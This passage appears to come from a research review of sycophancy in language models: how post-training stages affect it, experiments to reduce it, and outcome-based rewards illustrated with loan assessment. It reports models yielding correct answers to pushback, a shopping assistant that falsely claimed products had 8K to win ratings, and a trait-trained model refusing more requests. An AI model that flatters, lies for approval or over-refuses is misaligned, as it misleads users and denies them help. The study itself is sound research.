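| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
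| Advice, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | – |
| Advice, OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After SFT, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised four of the nine scores, by 4.2 points on average, but lowered four and left one unchanged, so the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

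The 92% figure overstates how much of the sycophancy on the opinion test was present after SFT, because a neutral model would score 50%. Counting only the score above 50%, Tülu 3 already had 83% of its later sycophancy after SFT. The averages also hide some large changes. When OLMo 3 advised Reddit posters who were in the wrong, preference training raised the share of comforting replies from 74% to 88% and the share that avoided direct guidance from 66% to 84%. It also cut the share that accepted the poster's account from 88% to 71%.

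The experiment cannot support the suggestion in the paper's title that human preferences are not to blame, because the preference labels for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 did not come from human raters, as Blank and colleagues describe. SmolLM3's developers reused Tülu 3's preference data, partly with new answers from the same two Qwen models that OLMo 3's developers had used. The results therefore show that these preference stages added little sycophancy on average, but not how much human raters would have added.

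### What rewards for correct answers changed

OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through RLVR after preference training, so comparing their last two checkpoints gives the closest direct evidence on outcome-like rewards. (SmolLM3's final model is instead a merge of two checkpoints.) The next table splits the three tests into their parts and gives 95% confidence intervals where Yang and colleagues report them. Across their three runs of the opinion questions, the standard deviation was at most 1.4 points.

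| Part of the test | OLMo 3 before RLVR | OLMo 3 after | Tülu 3 before RLVR | Tülu 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer, mathematics | 53.5 ± 2.5 | 60.6 ± 2.4 | 23.0 ± 2.1 | 24.6 ± 2.1 |
| Gave up a right answer, medicine | 82.2 ± 2.6 | 81.6 ± 2.6 | 69.9 ± 2.5 | 71.9 ± 2.5 |
| Sided with user, language-processing research | 79.8 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Sided with user, philosophy | 90.3 | 95.0 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
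| Sided with user, politics | 75.2 | 93.0 | 90.8 | 93.1 |
| Comforted user, general advice | 89.5 ± 1.1 | 88.7 ± 1.1 | 61.2 ± 1.7 | 60.7 ± 1.7 |
| Avoided direct guidance, general advice | 87.7 ± 1.2 | 89.8 ± 1.1 | 94.3 ± 0.8 | 93.8 ± 0.9 |
| Comforted a poster in the wrong | 87.6 ± 1.4 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 51.1 ± 2.2 | 52.6 ± 2.2 |
| Accepted a questionable premise | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 86.4 ± 1.1 | 88.2 ± 1.0 | 88.8 ± 1.0 |

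RLVR hardly changed Tülu 3's test scores. The score on each part of each test changed by at most 2.3 points, and most of the changes were within the margin of error.

OLMo 3 changed more, with its agreement with users' opinions rising by 11.7 points overall, more than the combined increase from SFT and preference training, and by 17.8 points on political questions. It also gave up correct answers more often in mathematics, where the confidence intervals do not overlap, but not in medicine. Its average on the advice test fell by about one point, mainly because it comforted fewer posters who were in the wrong. Yang and colleagues tested one released model per stage, so the intervals do not show how much these changes would vary if the developers repeated the training.

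The rise in mathematics may not reflect greater sycophancy, because SycEval counts only questions that the model first answers correctly. If RLVR taught OLMo 3 to solve some harder problems, the later checkpoint's score would include those problems, on which its answers would be easier to overturn. Blank and colleagues avoided this problem by using only questions that every model could answer, and found that OLMo 3's rate of giving in stayed stable through RLVR. Their objections also differed from SycEval's, however, so the choice of questions may not explain the different results. It can't explain the rise in agreement with opinions, because that test has no right answers and so doesn't filter questions by correctness.

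OLMo 3's last training stage rewarded more than correct answers. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, its developers extended the rewards beyond mathematics and code to general domains. They included 18,955 general-chat prompts in the final training of the Instruct model, the version that Yang and colleagues tested. Open-ended chat replies have no single correct answer, so a program can't check them as it can a sum or a piece of code. If another model scored those replies, the reward also reflected that model's preferences. The jump in agreement therefore can't be attributed to rewards for checked answers alone.

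The previous generation, OLMo 2, is a cleaner case. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an RLVR stage for problems with verifiable answers, such as mathematics. Yao and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B gave up correct answers when challenged more often after this stage than before it, though they plot the change without giving the numbers. Across the three models, rewarding correct answers did not reliably reduce sycophancy, and some forms increased in two of them.

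The models studied by Huang and Cai (2026) in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* included versions of OLMo 3 7B that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. Huang and Cai wrote a verdict on a moral question into the assistant's side of a conversation, had the user object, and recorded which of 240 questions made the model change the verdict. After allowing for how each model behaved without pressure, they found that the pre-trained model's pattern of changes removed 94% of the remaining error in predicting the pattern of a version trained on mathematics, and 91% for one trained on code. For the released Instruct model, which had also been through SFT and DPO, the figure was 9%. Mathematics and code rewards alone thus left the model vulnerable on largely the same questions as before, though these figures don't measure how often it changed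 its verdict.

### Why mathematics is an imperfect stand-in for loans

A typical mathematics prompt contains a problem but no user opinion about the answer. Two models that solve it equally well earn the same reward, even if one of them would drop its answer at the first objection, so any effect of the reward on sycophancy is a side effect. In loan assessment, the prompt may include the answer the lender hopes for, and an outcome reward could then penalise a model for agreeing when the lender is wrong.

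A lender who has met the applicant might predict repayment better than someone who has only read the file. A model trained on repayments would learn to follow lenders' opinions as far as they had proved accurate, which would be a sensible use of evidence rather than sycophancy. A model trained on arithmetic would not learn to do this, because a user's confidence does not change the correct answer.

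The usual mathematics reward also gives no credit for honest doubt, so it can't teach a model to keep saying "about 70% likely" to a hopeful lender. Neither OLMo 3 nor Tülu 3 ran the same final stage with a preference reward for comparison, so the checkpoints show what happened during RLVR, but not how much of it was due to the source of the reward.

### Following a claim and abandoning an answer

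Yao and colleagues argue that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. One is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". The other is capitulation, which means dropping an earlier answer when the user objects. They measured both in 13 checkpoints from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, using four sets of multiple-choice questions.

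Counting changed answers can mislead because a model may resist a claim only by having been more certain to begin with. Yao and colleagues therefore measured the model's lead, which is

lead = ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

and the push, which is the amount by which the claim shrinks that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

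Suppose the lender's model must say whether an applicant has missed a payment. It gives "yes" a probability of 60%, or log-odds of 0.41. The lender then says the record is clean, which lowers the log-odds by 1 and the probability of "yes" to 36%, so the model's answer changes to "no". A more certain model starts at 95%, or log-odds of 2.94. The same reduction takes it to 87%, so it still answers "yes" even though the lender's statement shifted its log-odds just as much.

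Yao and colleagues found that every pre-trained model shifted towards the option named in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was nearly always wrong. They compared ten pairs of claims in each model family and dataset, and in 196 of 200 cases the same claim had the stronger effect before and after post-training. Much of the effect came from merely mentioning an option. The neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" moved models at least half as far as the professor's opinion did. Post-training increased the weight given to the user's and professor's opinions in three families, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama models.

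Post-training also increased the leads by a factor of about two to twenty, depending on the model and dataset. The post-trained models therefore changed their answers less often than their pre-trained versions, even though claims in the prompt pushed them at least as strongly. This may partly explain why SFT lowered the SycEval scores of all three of Yang and colleagues' models.

Capitulation, by contrast, was generally more common in the released models than in the pre-trained ones. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three pre-trained models that could be tested kept most of their correct answers. Except for Qwen2.5's least certain answers, they gave up at most about 20% of even the less certain ones. Most of the released models gave up more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones.

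The stage at which capitulation increased varied by model family. In Tülu 3, it was highest after SFT and then fell with DPO, while in OLMo 2 it rose through SFT, DPO and RLVR. When the user's reply named a wrong answer, the post-trained models adopted it on 61% to 100% of questions. OLMo 2 abandoned all of its most certain answers in this way at every stage. Qwen2.5 Instruct abandoned only about a quarter of its most certain answers, which shows that post-training does not have to produce this much compliance.

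### Why studies disagree about the origin

Much of the disagreement arises because studies use different tests. Yao and colleagues cite the 2022 work by Perez and others, in which large pre-trained models already agreed with users' opinions and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. They also cite Wei and others, who found similar behaviour in Google's PaLM models with at least 62 billion parameters, and found that instruction tuning increased it. Both cited studies measured deference to an opinion in the prompt, whereas Blank and colleagues measured capitulation and found that it increased mainly during the DPO stage of OLMo 3's training.

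The wording of the objection may help explain why Yang and colleagues saw so little change in OLMo 3 during DPO. Every SycEval challenge names a wrong answer, while the main objections in Blank and colleagues' test do not. Blank and colleagues found that models gave in more often when the objection did name one, and OLMo 3 was already giving in to 60.5% of SycEval's challenges after SFT. DPO may therefore have made OLMo 3 give in more often to objections that name no answer, but had less room to raise the rate on SycEval. Both groups found that preference training made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to give in.

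The findings still partly conflict. The blogger nostalgebraist gave OpenAI's pre-trained models the questions on language-processing research from Perez's test and found little or no sycophancy, so the results must depend on the model as well as the test. Genadi and others found that pre-trained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time when simply challenged, far more often than the larger models Yao and colleagues tested.

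Huang and Cai also found capitulation before post-training in most of the 30 model lineages they followed, and its timing depended on the training data. Late in OLMo 3 7B's pre-training, its developers added text that included instructions and answers. Within 2,000 training steps, the extra chance that an opposing opinion would overturn the planted verdict rose from 24 to 59 percentage points. The model gave in more often to bare challenges 2,000 steps later. For Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, the extra chance stayed below 30 points until SFT, which raised it from 10 to 27. Between the end of pre-training and release, lineages typically changed by 11 points, some upwards and others downwards.

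The researchers had given these models a verdict to defend, right or wrong. The models in Yao and colleagues' test had reached a correct answer themselves, which may explain why they kept it more often. Huang and Cai also ran a control with a neutral remark in place of pressure, and OLMo 3, at the end of its first stage of pre-training, still abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time. SycEval has no such control, so part of the high scores of its pre-trained models may be inconsistency rather than sycophancy.

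### Sycophancy copied from other models

Preference training could still be responsible for a jump in sycophancy at SFT. Yang and colleagues caution that a sizeable part of the SFT data was written by leading commercial models, which had themselves been through preference training. If a developer collects answers from a chatbot that habitually comforts its users, SFT will copy the habit. Comparing checkpoints will then suggest that the habit began at SFT, although it may have started with human comparisons at another company. Yang and colleagues could not trace it further because commercial developers keep their training methods secret.

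This explanation seems most plausible for advice. In ELEPHANT, 19% of the human-written replies comforted the user, compared with 65% to 84% of the replies from the three models after SFT. The models are unlikely to have learned such a high rate from ordinary human advice. The explanation is less plausible for deference to a stated opinion, because Perez and Wei found it in models from 2022, before chatbot-written text was common.

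Yang and colleagues also tried to identify which training data caused the sycophancy. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing, and scored samples of the training data by how strongly they activated this direction. SFT and preference data had similar average scores in SmolLM3, while preference data scored higher in OLMo 3 and lower in Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each model came from SFT, which also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training.

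The scores are a doubtful measure of sycophancy. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consisted of school mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring data often contained named people and cheerful words, so the scores may partly reflect style. Strengthening the chosen direction also barely changed how sycophantic OLMo 3's written answers were.

Another weakness of counting examples is that DPO learns from the difference between two answers, not their average. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones, so preference training did favour the direction Yang and colleagues had found. In 1,000 pairs of human-written Reddit replies, the reply that readers preferred scored higher only about 52% of the time, which suggests that people favour higher-scoring replies slightly at most.

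None of these studies ran the more direct test of fine-tuning two copies of one pre-trained model on the same prompts, one with answers from people and the other with answers from a preference-trained chatbot. If only the second copy became sycophantic, much of the sycophancy these studies attribute to SFT would come from the chatbot's preference training.

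## Can rewards tied to outcomes reduce sycophancy?

Suppose a lender tells the model that an applicant's record is clean, although the file shows a missed payment. A reward for being right penalises the model for agreeing, but only if training includes conversations like this one. Mathematics training rarely includes them, which may be why the RLVR stages in OLMo and Tülu did not reliably make those models less sycophantic. Adding users' opinions to the prompts gives the model chances to agree or disagree during training, but what it learns depends on how often those users are right.

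### How often should the users be wrong?

The table shows the average reward for three simple habits in answering yes-or-no questions, assuming that the model is right 80% of the time by itself and that users' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0.

| Share of users who are right | Ignore the user | Always agree | Always contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
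| 95% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A reward for correct answers teaches the model to agree with users if they are nearly always right, and to contradict them if they are nearly always wrong. If they are right half the time, their opinions carry no information, and the model does best by relying on its own judgement.

Training models to be less sycophantic can overcorrect. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier attempts that left models rejecting users' correct claims or defending their own errors.

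Developers who write their own prompts can choose how often the user is right, but a lender training on old loans can't, because that depends on how good its credit officers were. A model that learned to follow accurate officers might also follow a new one with poor judgement.

### Rating advice after its consequences

One way to bring outcomes into preference training is to let raters see what happened before they choose. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants this way, using simulated consequences. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

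A conversation can be valued in two ways. Its foresight value is the benefit users expect when the conversation ends. Its hindsight value is the benefit predicted by a separate model of the world, which does not take the assistant's claims as evidence. The conversation can affect both values by influencing what the user buys, but only the foresight value also rises when the assistant makes a bad product sound good.

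In the shopping task, the assistant can see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper has a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying an unsuitable product is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable one is worth 1.

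Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K. If the assistant falsely says that the cheapest one does, the shopper buys it, expecting a benefit of 1. If the assistant tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing and expects 0. The lie therefore gets the higher rating at this point. Once the television arrives, the lie is worth −1 and the truth is still worth 0, so the truth gets the higher rating if the rating is given then. In an example from the experiment, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K when neither did, and the one trained with hindsight said that none of the three did.

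Llama 3.1 70B, rather than people, played the shopper, simulated the consequences and chose the better of two conversations, which gave 10,000 pairs for training. The method Liang and colleagues call RLHF therefore trains on an AI model's immediate preferences. Both versions learned from comparisons, and the main difference was whether the simulated rater was given the result of the purchase. Few studies of outcomes and preferences isolate the effect of the training signal this well.

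Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with PPO on simulated shoppers' immediate ratings. The shoppers' satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit of their decisions fell to −0.71. When the shoppers instead gave their ratings after seeing simulated consequences of their decisions, satisfaction was 0.41 and the benefit was 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the small assistant model simulated the consequences instead of a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers explain that an inaccurate simulation adds errors, but the assistant can't exploit them because they don't depend on what it told the shopper.

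They then recruited 200 people online to test two versions of Llama 3 8B, both trained with DPO. Each participant used one version, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it, which gave the regret rate.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
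|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the first row would have no reason to prefer either assistant, and might choose the one whose customers would later regret their purchases. Among people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction did not correlate significantly with the benefit they received.

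The experiment used ten shopping scenarios in which a product either met a stated requirement or did not, so the result was easy to reveal. Many purchases are harder to judge. People who bought nothing learned nothing more about the product, so an assistant that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase could still get a good rating.

The simulation also has to cover a long enough period. Liang and colleagues prove that as this period grows, the choices of a rater who goes by the benefits shown approach the choices they would make based on the full consequences. A simulation covering only the first six months of a loan could still favour bad advice if the borrower defaulted in the second year.

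Training on simulated shopping had only a small effect on a separate test of sycophancy. The test, part of a benchmark called TrustLLM, measures how far a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change. The score (lower is better) was 0.685 for the original Llama 3 8B, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight. Liang and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores. Average accuracy on the benchmark's tests for made-up information changed more, rising from 0.44 to 0.50 after training with hindsight, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. This pattern makes sense because the simulated shoppers wanted certain features but did not argue about the facts, so the assistant practised giving bad news but had little practice disagreeing with someone who was mistaken.

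### Correct answers under pressure

Beigi and colleagues' method, SMART, trains the model on two kinds of conversation. In one, the user objects to the model's correct answer. In the other, the user's question contains a factual mistake that the model knows enough to correct. A final answer earns a reward of 1 if it is factually correct and 0 if not.

The method also rewards the reasoning on the way to the answer. The researchers first had each model explore many lines of reasoning, branching more often where it was uncertain. They scored each step by how much it reduced the uncertainty about the answer:

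progress reward = uncertainty before the step − uncertainty after it

Uncertainty here is entropy, the average of −ln p over the possible answers, where p is each answer's probability. If two answers are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. A step that raises one of them to 90% lowers the entropy to 0.33 and receives a reward of 0.37. The researchers then used both rewards to train the model by reinforcement learning on the recorded reasoning.

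Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They report that it improved truthfulness under the two kinds of pressure by 31.9% to 46.4%, depending on the model and the comparison method. The search, the step rewards and the choice of conversations all differed from ordinary training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from rewarding correct answers.

The progress reward would also work badly for loans. Entropy falls by the same amount whether the model becomes sure of the right answer or the wrong one, so only the final reward distinguishes them. That may be enough for factual questions, but a loan assessor that moved from "about 70% likely" to 99% would receive a progress reward of 0.55 for making its forecast worse.

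### Honest answers without an answer key

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) come closer to testing the correctness reward by itself, although they are mainly interested in training without correct answers. They adapted the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check.

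The model sees a true-or-false question together with the user's opinion, and responds several times. Each response gives an answer and predicts what percentage of the group will answer "true". The reward has two parts:

reward = ln(actual share giving this answer / predicted share) + prediction score

The predicted share is the geometric mean of the group's predictions. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction of the group's answers and negative otherwise.

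Suppose the lender insists that the applicant has never missed a payment, and ten responses address whether that is true. Seven answer "false" and three answer "true", agreeing with the lender, while all ten predict that 60% will answer "false". The answer "false" is more common than predicted, so the first part of its reward is ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.15. For "true" it is ln(0.3/0.4), or −0.29. All ten lose 0.02 for their inaccurate prediction. The seven therefore receive about 0.13 each and the three about −0.31 each, so training makes the honest answer more likely.

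The method rewards answers that are more common than predicted, so a majority answer can still score badly. If all ten had predicted 80% for "false", it would have been less common than expected and would have scored worse than "true". People who hold an opinion usually take it as a sign that others hold it too, so they expect the group as a whole to underestimate how common it is. If responses form expectations in the same way, reporting the opinion honestly gives the best expected score. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a very large group a sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one, even if some of the other responses are sycophantic.

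On the true-or-false test, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The method did better than SMART and about as well as two other methods that use correct answers in training. One fine-tunes the model on artificial examples in which the user's opinion is unrelated to the truth, and the other adjusts only the parts of the network that seem responsible for sycophancy.

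Training with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm but a reward for known correct answers reduced sycophancy about as much as the truth serum did. So an ordinary correctness reward can work when the prompts contain the pressure that the model has to resist. However, the test used factual questions with two possible answers, which is the easiest case for both rewards.

The truth serum rewards a model for reporting what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. A lender could use it on loan applications whose outcomes won't be known for two years, to stop the model from echoing an optimistic credit officer. Only the repayments could show whether the model's own opinion was accurate. The method also uses much more computation than the three methods it was compared with, so Mytsyk and colleagues recommend it mainly where correct answers are scarce.

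Both rewards work only if some answers are honest to begin with. If all ten responses agreed with the lender and predicted that they would, each would earn zero. They would also earn zero under the correctness reward, because all ten would be wrong. The algorithm learns from differences within a group, so neither reward would change the model.

Why the truth serum works is less clear. Removing the prediction score eliminated the benefit, but a related method that asks for no predictions also reduced sycophancy. Both methods reward an answer more when fewer responses give it, and Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this explains the reduction. They tested four such methods on one dataset.

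### Telling the model who is judging

Developers often have plenty of flawed feedback but little they trust. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to make better use of the flawed feedback by describing the rater in each training prompt. After training, they told the model that its rater was strict.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with PPO to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Each simulated rater had a suggestibility s between 0.5 and 1.5. When the user's answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing with the user. When the answer was right, it received at least 1 for agreeing and 0 for disagreeing.

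If s is spread evenly over that range, wrongly agreeing earns 1 on average, the same as correcting the user, so a model without information about s loses nothing by always agreeing. With that information, it can earn more by correcting the user when s is below 1 and agreeing when s is above 1. Harris and colleagues then set the description to 0%, which represents a stricter rater than any used in training.

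| Version of the model | Wrongly agreed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without descriptions | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with true descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The two figures for the original model add up to 100%, so it apparently never rejected a correct sum and nearly all its mistakes came from agreeing too readily. The shuffled version shows that extra text in the prompt did not cause the improvement. The last row gives averages over nine trained copies that differed only in their random seed. Six learned to follow the description, and three remained about as sycophantic as before.

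The training did include raters who rewarded honesty (those with s below 1), so the model only had to extend a pattern already in its training data. In a second experiment with no comparable examples, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on political writing that always leaned left or right, labelled each text with its slant, and then asked for unbiased answers. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a version trained without labels and 82.0% for the original model before fine-tuning. Labelling reduced the drop caused by the biased data by a little under half.

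A lender with old preference comparisons could try something similar by recording which raters had checked the applicant's file. The addition experiment suggests the lender should train several copies of the model and test each one before relying on any of them.

### Preference pairs that teach when to give way

A model that never changes its answer when a user disagrees is also unreliable, because users are sometimes right. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) asked whether preference training could teach a model to change its answer only when it should.

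In the test, the model has evidence that gives it confidence p in its answer. Someone then says that the opposite is true and states how often they are right, r. If the two sources are independent, the model should switch when r is greater than p. Suppose the model is 70% sure that a payment was missed, and a colleague who is right 75% of the time says it wasn't. The odds are 2.3 to 1 for the model's answer and 3 to 1 for the colleague's, so the model should switch. If the model were 80% sure, its odds would be 4 to 1, and it should keep its answer.

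Yang and Yeung first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of preference pairs. One kind favoured keeping an answer when met with mere insistence, and the other favoured accepting a claim when its source gave reasons. Neither kind depended on how reliable the source was. They varied the weight on the second kind and compared the results with those from training on pairs chosen by the rule above. An unreliable source in this test is right half the time.

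| Training pairs | Held firm against mere insistence | Accepted a reliable source | Rejected an unreliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16% | 67% | 52% |
| Weight of 0 on accepting | 68% | 0% | 85% |
| Weight of 0.5 | 56% | 54% | 30% |
| Weight of 2 | 31% | 97% | 0% |
| Pairs that reflect reliability | about 74% | 100% | 100% |

In the middle rows, the model becomes either stubborn or gullible. A weight of 0.1 gave the highest score for resisting insistence (71%), but the resulting model accepted a reliable source only 25% of the time. A developer who tested only resistance would still choose that weight. With pairs that reflected reliability, the model kept or changed its answer when it should have. The more confident it was, the more reliable a source had to be to change its answer. Across a finer range of cases, its decisions followed the rule 84% of the time, compared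 with 64% for the original model.

The form of training made a large difference. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate only the preferred responses, it followed the rule 50% of the time. With IPO, another method that trains on pairs of responses, it did so 86% of the time. But Xie and colleagues found that training on pairs led to worse calibration than imitation, so neither form is better for every purpose.

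Yang and Yeung calculated the right response for every case instead of collecting human preferences, so their comparison labels were as accurate as an answer key. The result shows that DPO can reduce sycophancy when the right answer is known. Ordinary raters might not pick the same answers, since Sharma and colleagues found that raters were less reliable on harder misconceptions.

The trained model also relied on the accuracy a source claimed, even when a separate record of the source's accuracy contradicted the claim. This weakness matters with real users, because a credit officer who claimed to be right 95% of the time would probably have swayed the model in most disagreements. Although the model had trained only on decimals, it could handle "correct 75% of the time", but not "correct on about 3 of 4 comparable cases", where it followed the rule 43% of the time.

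### Rewarding truthfulness as a trait

The methods so far target disagreements with the user. OpenAI has tested a broader reward, for traits such as truthfulness, willingness to express doubt and concern for what might go wrong. In OpenAI's June 2026 paper *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared two models trained with the same amount of computation. One used OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement-learning tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of the mix with invented conversations in fields such as health, law and business, each with its own criteria for a good response.

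Some of those criteria reward a model for admitting uncertainty, which a 0-or-1 score for correct answers does not. In one comparison, a user whose eyes itched every spring demanded a definite diagnosis. The standard model diagnosed classic hay fever, while the trait-trained model called hay fever the best fit for the symptoms but added that it could not be certain online.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety, honesty and health advice, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on 3. One of the tests uses Perez's questions about sycophancy, but Jagadeesh and colleagues plot that result without stating the number. The overall gain is therefore better evidence about honesty in general than about sycophancy.

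In a control experiment, the researchers kept the same conversations but changed the reward to one for general helpfulness and following instructions. The resulting model did not significantly improve on the standard model in any of ten representative tests, while the trait-trained model did in seven. Training on difficult conversations was evidently not enough to make a model more honest when the reward was for helpfulness.

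Some of the change comes from the trait-trained model being more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests in the tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model, and refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. In cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also scored 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions, so the honesty training did not make it less capable.

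The comparison isn't quite between trait training and RLVR, because Jagadeesh and colleagues do not say what the standard mix contains. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), an open replication, partly addresses this by using public tasks with verifiable rewards, such as medical multiple-choice questions, for its ordinary training. Adding trait rewards improved GPT-OSS-20B's scores for the traits in fields it had not trained on, and its scores on general alignment tests. It also made the model harder to corrupt with prompts that asked it to play a harmful character.

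The results were much weaker on two other open models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that these newer models had less room to improve and needed better training conversations than the researchers had generated.

Like preference comparisons, trait rewards depend on somebody's view of a good response, but the criteria are written in advance. OpenAI describes one scenario that tests whether a model stays open to correction while helping with a complicated business decision. If the criteria for such a scenario gave credit for every change of mind, they would reward the habit that Yang and Yeung's model had to unlearn. To avoid this, whoever writes the criteria has to know when the user's correction is right.

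## What can outcome data not teach, and how are the two signals combined?

Repayment records cover only the loans that a lender made, and they show only whether the money was repaid. But using them to judge answers seems to avoid a problem with written criteria, which is that the author has to know in advance what a good answer looks like.

### Loans that nobody made

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 600. Of those borrowers, 90% repay. The 400 refused applicants would have repaid 60% of the time, but there is no record of this because they never got a loan. A model that learns from the approved loans and treats all applicants alike predicts 90% for everyone. The true rate across all 1,000 applicants is (540 + 240) / 1,000, or 78%. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Ten times as many approved loans would make the 90% estimate more precise, but it would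 still be too high for the full group of applicants.

Testing the model on other past loans would not expose the error. The lender approved those applicants too, so about 90% of them repaid and the model would look well calibrated.

The model can do better if the files contain everything the credit officers considered. It can then learn how low-income applicants behave from the few whom the lender accepted. But officers may also rely on an interview that the file doesn't record. If two applicants have identical files and the lender approves only the one who interviewed well, the model wrongly attributes that applicant's behaviour to the file rather than to what the officer noticed.

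One remedy is to approve a few refused applicants at random. If the lender approves one in ten, or 40 people, about 24 repay. Counting each of the 40 loans ten times brings the overall estimate back to 78%. However, about 16 of the loans default, and with only 40 loans, the estimated 60% repayment rate among refused applicants has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points.

The same gap affects other specialists. The models that learned to judge research from journal records never saw a paper that no journal accepted.

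### Noise, delay and changing conditions

Suppose 70% of ordinary applicants repay, and a lender wants to know whether applicants with a second job repay 75% of the time. The observed rate among n such loans has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), so it takes about 340 loans for two standard errors to equal the 5-point difference. Even then, if the true rate is 75%, the observed rate will be below 75% about half the time. If the lender has to estimate both rates, it needs about 640 loans in each group.

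Lee and colleagues suggest reducing both the noise and the wait by training on an estimate made partway through. Suppose that after one year 80% of borrowers are up to date, and 80% of those go on to repay. The other 20% are behind, and 30% of those repay. The overall repayment rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70%. The lender can label each loan 0.8 or 0.3 after a year instead of waiting for a 1 or a 0. These labels have a variance of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the final outcomes, so about 64 loans are as informative as 340. But the lender has to take the 80% and 30% repayment rates from older loans, and any error in them will carry over into the model.

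For world events, the intermediate estimate can be a later market price. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that prices were better labels than outcomes when few similar events were available, but worse when there were many. A price from partway through the market sometimes worked better than either.

The number of loans also overstates the evidence when they were all made in the same economy. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on economic indicators during a boom may fail in a downturn. If all 340 loans date from one good year, a model can learn a lot from them about that year but almost nothing about a recession. Delay makes this worse, since the newest completed two-year loans began two years ago. Forecasters of public events also have only a short recent period to learn from if they are to avoid parametric leakage.

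The lender's own actions can change the outcome too. Suppose applicants with irregular incomes repay 60% of the time without help and 85% of the time if an adviser phones them every month. The lender phones them all. A model trained on the results will rate them as fairly safe, and a lender who trusts it may stop phoning, after which repayment falls back to 60%. The lender can't see this risk in the records, because every irregular earner in them received the calls. To learn what the calls achieve, the lender would have to phone only a randomly chosen half of these applicants.

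### Right for the wrong reasons

Turtel and colleagues train a model on events and reward only its final probability. Applied to loans, the same method could reinforce careless reasoning, such as overlooking a second mortgage, if the borrower repaid anyway.

A good result is weaker evidence of good reasoning when bad reasoning often succeeds too. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) works this out for step-by-step reasoning. A correct result may come from reasoning that was valid throughout or from reasoning that went wrong and recovered. The result is evidence for whichever of the two was more likely to produce it, and if both were equally likely to, it does not help tell them apart.

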